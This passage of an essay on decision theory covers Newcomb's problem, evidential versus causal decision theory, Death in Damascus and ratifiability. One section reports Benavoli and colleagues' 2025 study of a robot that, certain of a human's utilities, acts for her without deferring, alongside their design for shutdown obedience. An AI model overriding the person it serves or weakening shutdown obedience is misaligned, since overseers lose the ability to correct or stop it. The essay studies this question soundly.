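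Bracketing is also in tension with the small-improvement argument. The musician's extra $1,000 does not settle her choice, because the reasons on each side were never exactly balanced. The philosopher Brian Hedden likewise argues that if it is unclear which option is better for one person, a small benefit to somebody else need not decide the matter. Kollin and colleagues answer that this begs the question, since on their view the unclear comparison provides no reason either way. Their main positive argument is that bracketing agrees with common sense about cases like the donation. This gives it some support, but they designed the theory for those cases.

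They conclude that altruists should generally favour effects in the near future. This also requires our credences about the far future to be very imprecise, and they report that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision is large enough. Someone who accepts Elga's argument can avoid the problem by denying that rational credences can be imprecise. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as his paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, responds this way to a related argument for cluelessness.

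### An assistant for someone who cannot rank her options

Research on AI safety also uses incomplete preferences. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a game in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility, which it has to learn from her choices. The robot can carry out a plan at once, do nothing, or defer to her. If she has complete preferences and never makes mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain of her utilities, the robot always does better by choosing for her than by deferring.

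Now suppose that she has two utility functions and must choose between options that she cannot rank. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she averages the two functions with a weight that varies randomly around a mean. For example, a plan has utilities of 10 and 6, and the status quo 6 and 10. If her weight on the first function averages 0.6, the plan is worth 8.4 on average and the status quo 7.6. But she chooses the status quo whenever the weight falls below 0.5, which happens about 16 per cent of the time if the weight is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A robot that is certain of the average values treats those choices as mistakes. It expects to lose 0.16 × 0.8, or about 0.13 units of utility, by deferring to her, so it doesn't defer. Benavoli and colleagues see the same flaw in the usual way of training language models on human preferences, where people have to pick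 the better of two answers even if they cannot compare them.

Their remedy is to let her report that two options are incomparable and to have the robot keep both utility functions. They prove that, if she makes no mistakes, no other action is then better than deferring. But this does not guarantee that the robot will defer. In the example, carrying out the plan yields 10 and 6, while deferring leads to the status quo, which yields 6 and 10. Neither is better on both functions, so the robot may also go ahead without asking. The case for incomplete preferences also depends on the assumption about random weights and on the robot's certainty. In their model, a robot that is uncertain enough about her utilities can have reason to defer even to someone who makes mistakes.

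The incomplete preferences in these results are the human's. A separate result concerns a robot that must obey an instruction to shut down or to stay on. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the value of obeying and the value of the robot's task add up. Obedience then needs a bonus larger than anything the robot could gain from its tasks, and with an unlimited number of tasks no finite bonus is large enough. So they put obedience first, and count the value of the tasks only between options that obey equally well. This ordering is complete, since it ranks every pair of options, but it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because no gain on the tasks could compensate for even a tiny chance of disobeying. Benavoli and colleagues recognise that this is a problem for a rule against killing, which, taken literally, might forbid a robot to drive at all. They think a shutdown instruction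 is clear enough to avoid the problem, and their model assumes that the human is never mistaken about that instruction.

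## From 1969: Newcomb's problem and two ways to compute the expectation

Even someone with exact credences and complete preferences can get two opposite answers from expected utility theory, because there are two ways to compute the expectation. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made this widely known in 1969 with a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. The difficulty did not arise in the umbrella calculation, because carrying an umbrella was assumed to have no bearing on the weather. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about a hidden state of the world but has no effect on it.

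### Two boxes

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagines a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both. The being put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

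| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she values every dollar equally, and let r be the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever choice she makes. The expected payoffs, conditional on each choice, are:

- one box: r × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

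Taking one box has the higher conditional expected payoff when r, the probability that the prediction is correct, is greater than 0.5005. If r is 0.9, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Nozick wanted the prediction to be almost certainly correct, and presumed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. But the expected payoffs at 0.6 are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both, and the statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks that many people would take one.

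The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. If the million is there, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both therefore dominates taking only the opaque box, meaning that it has the better outcome in every state. Nozick added a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whatever the friend sees, he will hope that the chooser takes both.

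Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it was. In the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31.4 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 21.3 per cent one box in 2009, compared with 39.0 and 31.2 per cent in 2020. Two-boxers therefore made up about 60 per cent of those who took a side in 2009 and 56 per cent in 2020.

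### When dominance is a safe guide

Following dominance can lead to a very bad choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. Suppose that passing adds 10 to his utility and the effort of studying subtracts 1. Not studying is then better by 1 whether he passes or fails. But studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, against 3 for not studying.

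Dominance is a safe guide only if the states are independent of the acts, and this independence can be evidential or causal. A state is evidentially independent of an act if learning that the agent performs the act would not change the state's probability. It is causally independent if the act does not affect whether the state obtains. The exam result depends on studying in both senses, and the weather is independent of the umbrella in both. The contents of the opaque box are causally but not evidentially independent of the choice. Dominance therefore recommends taking both boxes if causal independence is enough, but does not apply if evidential independence is also required.

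Savage's formula can recommend either choice, depending on how the chooser describes the states, because it weighs each act's outcomes by the states' unconditional probabilities. If the states are "the million is there" and "it is not", and she gives each a credence of one half, taking one box has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both has one of $501,000. If the states are instead "the prediction is correct" and "it is wrong", with credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, and neither act dominates the other. These new states are evidentially independent of her choice, since the predictor is 90 per cent reliable either way, but they depend causally on it, because once the prediction has been made, her choice determines whether it is correct.

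### Which probabilities go into the average

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) had offered a formula that works for any set of states:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A & S), summed over the states S,

where P(S | A) is the probability of S conditional on the act, defined as P(S & A)/P(A). This is the rule of evidential decision theory, or EDT. V measures how welcome the news would be that one had performed A. The formula handles the exam correctly, because the chance of passing is higher given that the student studies. In Newcomb's problem it gives the calculation with r, and recommends one box.

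The formula requires the chooser to have a credence in her own act, since P(A) is in the denominator. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that nobody can have such credences while deliberating, and rejected the whole debate for that reason. James Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may have credences about anything, including what she will do.

Robert Stalnaker suggested a different kind of probability in a letter of 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed his idea in a paper of 1978. They replaced P(S | A) with the probability that S would obtain *if* the agent were to do A:

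U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would obtain) · u(A & S).

This is a form of causal decision theory, or CDT. Let p be the chooser's credence that the million is in the box. Since her choice has no effect on the contents, p is also the probability that the million would be there if she took one box, and the probability that it would be there if she took both. One box is therefore worth 1,000,000p and both boxes 1,000,000p + 1,000, so CDT recommends both whatever p is. (In some other problems p matters, and CDT's advice can then change while the agent is making up her mind.)

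Gibbard and Harper's formula runs into trouble with chance. It may be neither true that a coin would land heads if one tossed it nor true that it would land tails, and then the probabilities do not add up to 1. David Lewis avoided this in *Causal decision theory* (1981) by building causation into the states. His states are dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies completely how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. If K is such a hypothesis,

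U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(K & A).

The student might give a credence of 0.3 to passing whatever he does, 0.2 to failing whatever he does, and 0.5 to passing only if he studies. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and not studying has an expected utility of 3, as before. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the million is there whatever she does, and the other is that it is missing whatever she does, so taking both boxes is again better by $1,000. "The prediction is correct" is not a dependency hypothesis, because it doesn't specify how the money depends on her choice. Lewis thought his version and the other causal theories had more in common than it seemed.

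EDT and CDT both maximise an expected utility, over the same outcomes with the same utilities. They differ only in the probability they assign to finding the million after taking one box, which is r for EDT and p for CDT. Representation theorems do not show which theory is right. Jeffrey had a theorem for the evidential formula, Brad Armendt proved one for a causal formula in 1986, and Joyce constructed one in 1999 that yields either theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

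### The smoking lesion

A medical example seems to count heavily against EDT. Susan believes that smoking does not cause cancer. Smokers get cancer more often because a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. She enjoys smoking and would rather smoke whether or not she is going to get cancer. Suppose cancer has a utility of −100 and smoking a utility of 5, and that 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers get cancer. By Jeffrey's formula, smoking is worth −80 + 5 = −75 and abstaining −20, so by EDT she should abstain. But abstaining would not protect her. If c is her credence that she will get cancer, CDT values smoking at −100c + 5 and abstaining at −100c, so she should smoke.

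Even Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, thinks it is clear that Susan should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. CDT's defenders complain that EDT favours acts that bring good news even when those acts make things worse, a policy Gallow calls "managing the news" in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*.

Ellery Eells answered in the early 1980s that EDT, properly applied, also recommends that Susan smoke. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, which Susan can notice if she has it. Suppose that 85 per cent of people who feel the craving get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Once Susan notices her craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about cancer, so smoking is worth −85 + 5 = −80 and abstaining −85. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, the tickle being the craving. Eells argued that it also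 makes EDT recommend both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the chooser's beliefs and desires are the common cause of her choice and the prediction. If she knows what they are, her choice is no further evidence about the box.

The tickle defence assumes that people know their own beliefs and desires and act on them. Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who don't. Paul Horwich pointed out that someone may know what she believes and wants without being sure how these will lead her to a choice. Eells responded in 1984 with a version that follows the agent through her deliberation. Howard Sobel argued that this still did not make EDT agree with CDT in every case, and that where they did agree, EDT gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Simon Huttegger developed the approach further in 2023, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he accepts that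 the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does.

The lesion might also affect which decision rule people use. Ahmed considers this absurd, because a lesion that made people smoke would also affect those who had never heard of the correlation, and for them the two theories recommend the same choice. Eells thought that a common cause could not affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies with a story in which everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows the medical facts. Since people in the story have the same desires and beliefs, the remaining explanation for the correlation is that the lesion inclines them towards CDT. He answers Eells by pointing out that careful philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades.

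Neal's story includes no craving to notice, so people should abstain according to EDT and smoke according to CDT. Neal would smoke. But the near-unanimous verdict on Susan was about the ordinary story, where applying EDT can give the same answer because of the tickle. An EDT defender can therefore accept that verdict and still abstain in Neal's version.

### A prisoner and her copy

The tickle defence is least convincing when two agents reason in similar ways. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two isolated people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the dilemma the same prizes as Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand.

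| | Copy leaves the thousand | Copy takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take the thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Now suppose the other prisoner is an exact copy of the chooser. Her choice is excellent evidence of what the copy does, so under EDT she should leave the thousand. But she cannot influence the copy, so under CDT she should take it. Lewis described simulation as the best predictive process, and a copy in the same predicament is a simulation of the chooser. The timing of the copy's choice makes no difference.

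The other prisoner need not be a close copy of the chooser for EDT and CDT to disagree. Lewis averaged the chooser's credence that the other prisoner will match her if she takes the money and her credence that he will match her if she leaves it. EDT and CDT disagree whenever this average is above (1 + k)/2, where k is the smaller prize divided by the larger. This threshold is again 0.5005 for prizes of a thousand and a million, and it is 0.55 for prizes of a thousand and ten thousand. Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life, so Lewis rejected the excuse that one need not have views about "goofball cases".

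It is less clear how often they are Newcomb problems. An ordinary person who already knows how people like her behave will learn little about a stranger from her own choice, so EDT too recommends that she take the thousand.

### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers leave with $900,000 on average and two-boxers with $101,000. One-boxers ask why two-boxers are poor if two-boxing is so clever. Lewis used this taunt as the title of a short 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, in which he replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, since it was not in the box when they chose. He wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already drawn the same moral, that anyone good at predicting behaviour can arrange for irrational people to get rich.

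One-boxers are right that they get more on average, but the averages compare people who were offered different boxes. Among people whose opaque box held the million, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same was true among those whose opaque box was empty. Two-boxers can therefore argue that every one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes. The two sides disagree about which comparison matters. The answer depends on whether the contents of the opaque box count as part of the chooser's circumstances or as something her choice gives her evidence about, so neither comparison gives an independent reason to prefer one theory.

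Lewis hoped to show that even one-boxers must accept his moral, but could not. He imagined a predictor who promises to reward whatever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. Once the chooser believes the promise, the choice the predictor plans to reward has the higher conditional expectation, so it is rational by that standard. The predictor therefore cannot keep the promise, and EDT's followers are never in the two-boxers' position. Lewis called the result a standoff. Adam Bales defends this view in *Richness and rationality*, arguing that the appeal to riches does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

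Other causal theorists have tried to connect rationality with riches. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the mark of a rational person is how much wealth her choices create in the long run, not how much she has. By this measure, taking the second box always creates $1,000, while finding the million creates nothing because it was already there. The two-boxer has to adopt a new causal theory to make this connection.

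CDT's defenders can also advise people to prepare. Someone who expects to meet the predictor next year has a causal reason to become the sort of person who takes one box, because that will affect the prediction. When the boxes are in front of her, CDT still calls taking only one a mistake, even though it was rational to acquire the disposition to make it. Many people find that combination uncomfortable. (Some later theorists, from 2009 on, judge the disposition or policy instead of the single act.)

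### A predictor one could build

Ahmed wrote in 2014 that Newcomb's problem describes a "science-fictional situation that never has faced and never will face any real person". José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2018 that none of the proposed real-life examples is a genuine Newcomb problem. He challenged anyone who thinks the problem counts against EDT to describe a case fully and explain how a rational person could acquire the conditional probabilities the case requires. Neal tries to meet this challenge with a predictor who uses only ordinary statistics.

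1. The predictor sorts people into categories by such facts as where they were born, how tall they are, whether they have taken a philosophy course and how large their brains are.
2. He finds out how often people in each category take one box. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, so he lies to a sample of people. He tells them that his predictions have a certain accuracy, perhaps bribes others to vouch for it, and watches what they choose.
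3. He checks whether the frequencies he found would really allow that accuracy. If not, he tries a lower figure on a new sample, until the accuracy he claims is one he can achieve.
4. He then makes real predictions, using a random device where necessary so that he is right equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers.

In one of Neal's numerical examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor predicts the majority choice in each category, he is right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. If he instead predicts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger category, he is right about 77 per cent of both groups.

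Whether this is a Newcomb problem depends on what the chooser knows. Suppose she knows these figures but not her own category. Taking one box is then evidence that she belongs to the smaller category. Her credence that the million is there is 0.77 if she takes one box and 0.23 if she takes both, so EDT values one box at about $770,000 and both boxes at about $231,000. If she learns her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. Neal suggests that the predictor use traits that people don't know they have, such as gene variants, or keep his categories secret.

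A real chooser also knows a great deal about herself that the predictor doesn't. Someone with an unusual upbringing may suspect that statistics about other people do not apply to her. Neal calculated what various choosers should believe about a predictor with an overall accuracy of 70 per cent. A chooser who knows her own category of people should still trust that figure if all the categories look alike to her, but her confidence can change if they look different. In his most extreme example, the chooser belongs to a small category and has definite expectations about how its members choose. She should think the predictor 77 per cent likely to be right if she takes one box, but only 29 per cent likely if she takes both.

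Neal does not count that last case as a Newcomb problem, because he requires the chooser's confidence to be close to the predictor's overall accuracy whichever way she chooses. But Lewis's test requires only that her average confidence across the two choices exceed 50.05 per cent, and here it is about 53. EDT still recommends taking one box, which has an expected value of $769,000, against $714,000 for taking both. The theories therefore conflict in a wider range of cases than Neal's condition suggests.

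Nobody has built such a predictor, and Neal accepts that whether one would meet all his conditions is an empirical question. In the closest experiment he discusses, published in 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65 per cent took one box. The program did not exist, and only about a dollar was at stake. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. They chose the rule to fit the same 40 people, so the figure is probably too high, but accuracy well above 50.05 per cent looks attainable. Neal has a good answer to Ahmed's charge of science fiction, and he at least offers Bermúdez a detailed proposal.

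### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal argues for taking both boxes using a simpler problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. Suppose that 80 per cent of adults in Toronto would make the same choice, and that participants know this but don't know which choice it is. The predictor does know, and fills everyone's opaque box if the majority would take one box, but leaves them all empty if the majority would take both. A participant who sees herself as a typical Torontonian should be 80 per cent confident that her choice is the majority's. Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is then $800,000, and that of taking both is $201,000.

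In this version, the two-boxers in Toronto always end up $1,000 richer than the one-boxers, because either everyone finds the million or nobody does. Neal concludes that the question about riches has no force here, which is true within one city. But if 80 per cent of people one-box in half of all cities and 80 per cent two-box in the other half, one-boxers average $800,000 across all the cities and two-boxers $201,000. A defender of EDT can still ask the question about that larger group.

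Neal's main argument is that a common cause explains the link between choice and prediction in all these cases. The cause is easy to picture in the lesion story, but in a realistic Newcomb problem it might be a mixture of ancestry, religion, books and schooling that nobody could separate. Neal thinks that if the chooser knew exactly how these causes linked her to the people the predictor had studied, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible set of causes, he concludes that she also does best to take both boxes when she does not know which set is real. He suspects that people take one box because the uncertainty confuses them, as Shafir and Tversky had suggested.

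The philosopher John Pollock had earlier made the same kind of argument, in which a gene determines the prediction and a test reveals which variant the chooser has. She would take both boxes after either result, so she should take both without the test. Ahmed answers that the test changes the problem, because her choice is evidence about what is in the box only until she learns the result. Assuming that this difference is irrelevant amounts to assuming that EDT is false. The same answer applies to Neal's argument, because it extends the sure-thing principle to states about which the choice is evidence, and that extension is inconsistent with EDT.

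This answer can give someone who follows EDT a reason to refuse free information. Suppose that the chooser in Neal's example with two categories is unexpectedly offered a free test of her category after the predictor has filled the boxes, and that accepting it is not evidence about her category. If she takes the test, she will take both boxes whatever it shows, and she can expect about $312,000. If she refuses and takes one box, her expectation under EDT is $770,000. So EDT implies that she should pay up to $458,000 to avoid the test. Someone who maximises expected utility by CDT never has reason to avoid free information, and Michael Nielsen showed in 2024 that this is true only of CDT. An EDT follower can reply that people who stay ignorant and take one box do end up richer, which leads back to Lewis's standoff.

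### A predictor that simulates the chooser

Neal argues that statistics could not make the predictor nearly infallible, and that near-perfect accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the chooser's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. Under functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, this simulation would be conscious and its experience would be just like a real person's. Someone making the choice then could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation, so Neal concludes that CDT too recommends taking one box.

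To see why, suppose she gives each possibility a credence of one half, and in either case cares about how much money the real participant gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put the million in the real participant's box. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. Neal adds that if the predictor runs several simulations, each somewhat unreliable, choosing at random may be better than either fixed choice.

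Lewis also discussed simulated choosers, and he would take the thousand however accurate the copy was. But his chooser knows that she is not the copy and that nothing she does can affect whether she gets the million. Neal's chooser knows neither, so, as he acknowledges, she may no longer be facing Newcomb's problem. Neal's conclusion also depends on whether the simulation is conscious and what it cares about. If it is not conscious, anyone who is consciously deliberating can infer that she is the real participant, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. CDT also recommends this if the simulation is conscious but cares only about money it will receive itself, because it will receive none.

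## From 1978: choices whose expected utility changes as one decides

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes no matter how confident the chooser is that the million is there. In other problems, its recommendation depends on how likely she thinks each hidden state is, and what she expects to do gives her evidence about which state is actual. As she leans towards the recommended act, the expected utilities shift until another act has a higher expected utility.

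### An appointment in Aleppo

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which also introduced their causal formula. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death fills his appointment book weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions of where people will be, and someone survives the day only if the book has the wrong city.

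Suppose the man knows all this before he sets out. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the prediction be right 90 per cent of the time whichever city he chooses.

| | Appointment in Damascus | Appointment in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Let q be his credence that the appointment is in Aleppo. By CDT, staying is worth 10q and going is worth 10(1 − q). He cannot change the book, but his choice is evidence of what it says, so q depends on how likely he thinks he is to go. If his credence in going is a, then

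q = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

When he leans towards staying, with a = 0.2, q is 0.26. Staying is then worth 2.6 and going 7.4, so he should go. But once he leans towards going, with a = 0.8, staying is worth 7.4 and going 2.6, so he should stay.

Someone who calculates expected utility only once will not notice that deciding changes it. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes a man who thinks there is only a 0.01 per cent chance that he would travel to Aleppo. He concludes that staying in Damascus is almost certainly fatal, so he flees. But his decision to flee undermines the 0.01 per cent estimate on which he based it.

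EDT is stable here, because it uses probabilities conditional on each act. Staying and going are both worth 1 whatever he is inclined to do, so even a small travel cost is a reason to stay. (Functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares defend in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also tells him to stay and save the fare.)

### Ratifiable acts

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility according to the credences the agent would have if she were sure of choosing it. In Newcomb's problem, someone sure of taking one box is confident that the million is there, and would get $1,000 more by taking both. Only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so Jeffrey could recommend it without adopting a causal formula.

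In the Damascus case, neither act is ratifiable. If the man is sure he will stay, q is 0.1, so staying is worth 1 and going is worth 9. If he is sure he will go, the values are reversed.

Other problems have several ratifiable acts. In one, a benefactor takes Death's place. He leaves a gift worth 10 in Aleppo if he predicts that the man will go there, and one worth 5 in Damascus if he predicts that the man will stay. If the man is sure he will go, Aleppo has an expected utility of 9 and Damascus 0.5; if he is sure he will stay, Aleppo has 1 and Damascus 4.5. Both choices are ratifiable, so Jeffrey's test does not rule out choosing the smaller gift.

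The philosopher Anil Gupta devised a case in which the only ratifiable act looks like the wrong one. Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how certain lesions affect people, cigar smokers would do slightly better with cigarettes, cigarette smokers would do slightly better with cigars, and both would do worst by giving up. Non-smokers do best by not smoking, so that is the only ratifiable act. But if Samantha starts settling on cigars, she has excellent evidence that not smoking would be worst for her. The philosopher Andy Egan abandoned ratifiability as a requirement because of this case. Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, replies that Samantha could let a random device choose between cigars and cigarettes. With suitable odds, this would also be ratifiable, and clearly better for her than not smoking. The reply works only if she has such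 a device and using it gives no more evidence about her lesions than wavering between the two does.

### Deliberation that settles

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process with many small steps. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the idea to a 1982 paper in which Skyrms used a case like Damascus with a "mean demon" in place of Death. The agent calculates the expected utilities of her acts and becomes somewhat more confident that she will do the one with the highest. She treats that change as new evidence and calculates again. She stops when a further calculation would not change her credences.

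One way to take a step is to multiply the credence in each act by that act's expected utility, then divide by the average expected utility of the acts, weighted by the current credences. If the man in Damascus starts with a credence of 0.2 in going, the average is 0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 3.56, so his new credence is 0.2 × 7.4/3.56, or about 0.42. The next two steps raise it to 0.48 and then 0.50. The process settles at one half, where q is also one half and both acts are worth 5. If the journey lowers his utility by 1 whatever happens, the process settles at a credence of about 0.44 in going.

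Under some rules for adjusting credences, deliberation never settles. In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Sona Ghosh computed the process for an assassin who may have a brain lesion that makes people both readier to shoot and certain to miss. The rule just described led to a steady credence of about 0.32 in shooting. Under another rule, which the mathematician John Nash had used in game theory, the credence ended up alternating between about 0.07 and 0.86. It settled only when Ghosh made each step smaller than the last. Deliberation that does settle can still lead to a worse outcome. In the case of the benefactor's gifts, a man whose credence in going to Aleppo starts below about 0.29 becomes steadily surer of staying and ends up with the smaller gift.

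In 2012 James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, gave a reason for deliberating this way. He held that an agent should act on her expected utilities only if they take account of all the free evidence she has about what her acts would cause. Her own leanings are part of that evidence, so acting on the first calculation is like asking for another card in blackjack without looking at the one already in her hand.

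This leaves the man in Damascus with two equally good acts. Frank Arntzenius, who had used Skyrms's method in 2008, tentatively concluded that decision theory evaluates the credences a person has in her acts when she finishes deliberating, not the acts themselves. Joyce thought the man could pick either act, since at that point both maximise expected utility. Whichever he picks, he will then wish he had picked the other. Discussing the assassin, Joyce replied that an agent at equilibrium does not fully trust the beliefs behind such regrets, because they come from a choice that does not affect the hidden state. But in Damascus these later beliefs are accurate, since 90 per cent of the people who pick Aleppo find Death there.

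### What a coin is worth

Suppose Death cannot predict how a fair coin will land. Someone who lets the coin choose his city survives half the time, whatever is in the book. In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed offers the man such a coin for a small fee. Under CDT, staying and going are each worth 5 at the end of his deliberation, and tossing the coin is worth 5 minus the fee, so he should refuse however small the fee is. Ahmed called this "absurd advice", because half of those who pay survive, but only one in ten of those who refuse do. Under EDT, staying and going are each worth 1, so he should pay anything up to 4.

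Joyce answered that the man would be paying for a one-half chance of survival, which he already has. The man knows that the city he picks will probably be fatal and that the other would probably be safe. But until he picks, he does not know which is which, so on his current evidence he is equally likely to live or die in each. This follows from the causal formula, but the man also knows that only one in ten people who reason this way live. Even Harper, who finds Joyce's arguments strong enough to consider giving up ratifiability, says he would be unwilling to pick either city against a perfect predictor.

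CDT gives different advice if the man can buy the coin before he faces the choice. In Joyce's version, the predictor also forecasts whether the man will buy, and sends the assassins to a random city if he expects a purchase. Suppose the man gives himself a one in ten chance of surviving an ordinary choice later. Buying the coin now is worth 5 minus the fee, and facing the choice is worth 1, so by CDT he should pay up to 4. Joyce sees no conflict between the two pieces of advice, because in the second case the man is predicting his later pick, not yet deciding it. Even so, the man would pay up to 4 to avoid the choice but, once he faced it, would pay nothing for the same coin.

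### The psychopath button

Few people feel strongly that either city is the right choice in the Damascus case, but most have a firm view about a decision in Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he would rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

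Let refraining be worth 0, pressing 10 if Paul is not a psychopath, and pressing −100 if he is. Suppose 5 per cent of those who refrain and 90 per cent of those who press are psychopaths. Paul is at first almost sure he will refrain, so his credence that he is a psychopath is about 0.05. Pressing then has a causal expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so by CDT he should press. But if he becomes sure he will press, that credence rises to 0.9, and the causal expected utility of pressing falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. Egan reported that nearly everyone thinks Paul should not press.

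Joyce replies that the first calculation is premature. As Paul leans towards pressing, he suspects more strongly that he is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. Pressing and refraining have equal expected utility when his credence that he is a psychopath reaches 1/11, since 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0. At that point his credence that he will press is about 0.05, and CDT permits him either to press or to refrain. CDT therefore no longer recommends pressing, but Egan's objection remains, because most people think that pressing is wrong, not just optional.

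Joyce gives such intuitions little weight, since psychologists have found many errors of judgement that persist after reflection. Harper suspects that people's moral objection to killing influences their verdict even when they are supposed to ignore it. A version of the case with a harmless button could test this. But the numbers alone seem to favour refraining, since Paul risks losing 100 to gain 10, and deciding to press would give him evidence that his chance of losing is 90 per cent.

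Other causal theorists dispute how Egan sets up the choice. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that the objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan uses one description of the choice when judging it and another, inconsistent description when applying CDT. Cantwell still accepts that the example exposes a problem, because CDT can recommend an act that, once the agent has decided on it, looks worse than an alternative.

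Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, thinks that Egan's cases refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem already does. However, taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box holds, while pressing the button is much worse than not pressing it if Paul is a psychopath. One can therefore accept the dominance argument for taking both boxes and still think that Paul should not press.

### Three dollars in the other box

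In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) replace the threat of death with a sale. A buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer values every dollar equally.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. Likewise, the second is full with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. According to CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he should buy one. But whichever box he buys is full only 25 per cent of the time, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3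 = $0.25 on average, and according to EDT he should decline.

Joyce's treatment of the psychopath button does not help here, because it depends on Paul's deliberation reaching a point where refraining is as good as pressing. For the buyer, declining is never as good as buying, since the inequality holds for any credences he could have, including those at the end of deliberation. No act is ratifiable either, because someone sure of declining would expect both boxes to be full.

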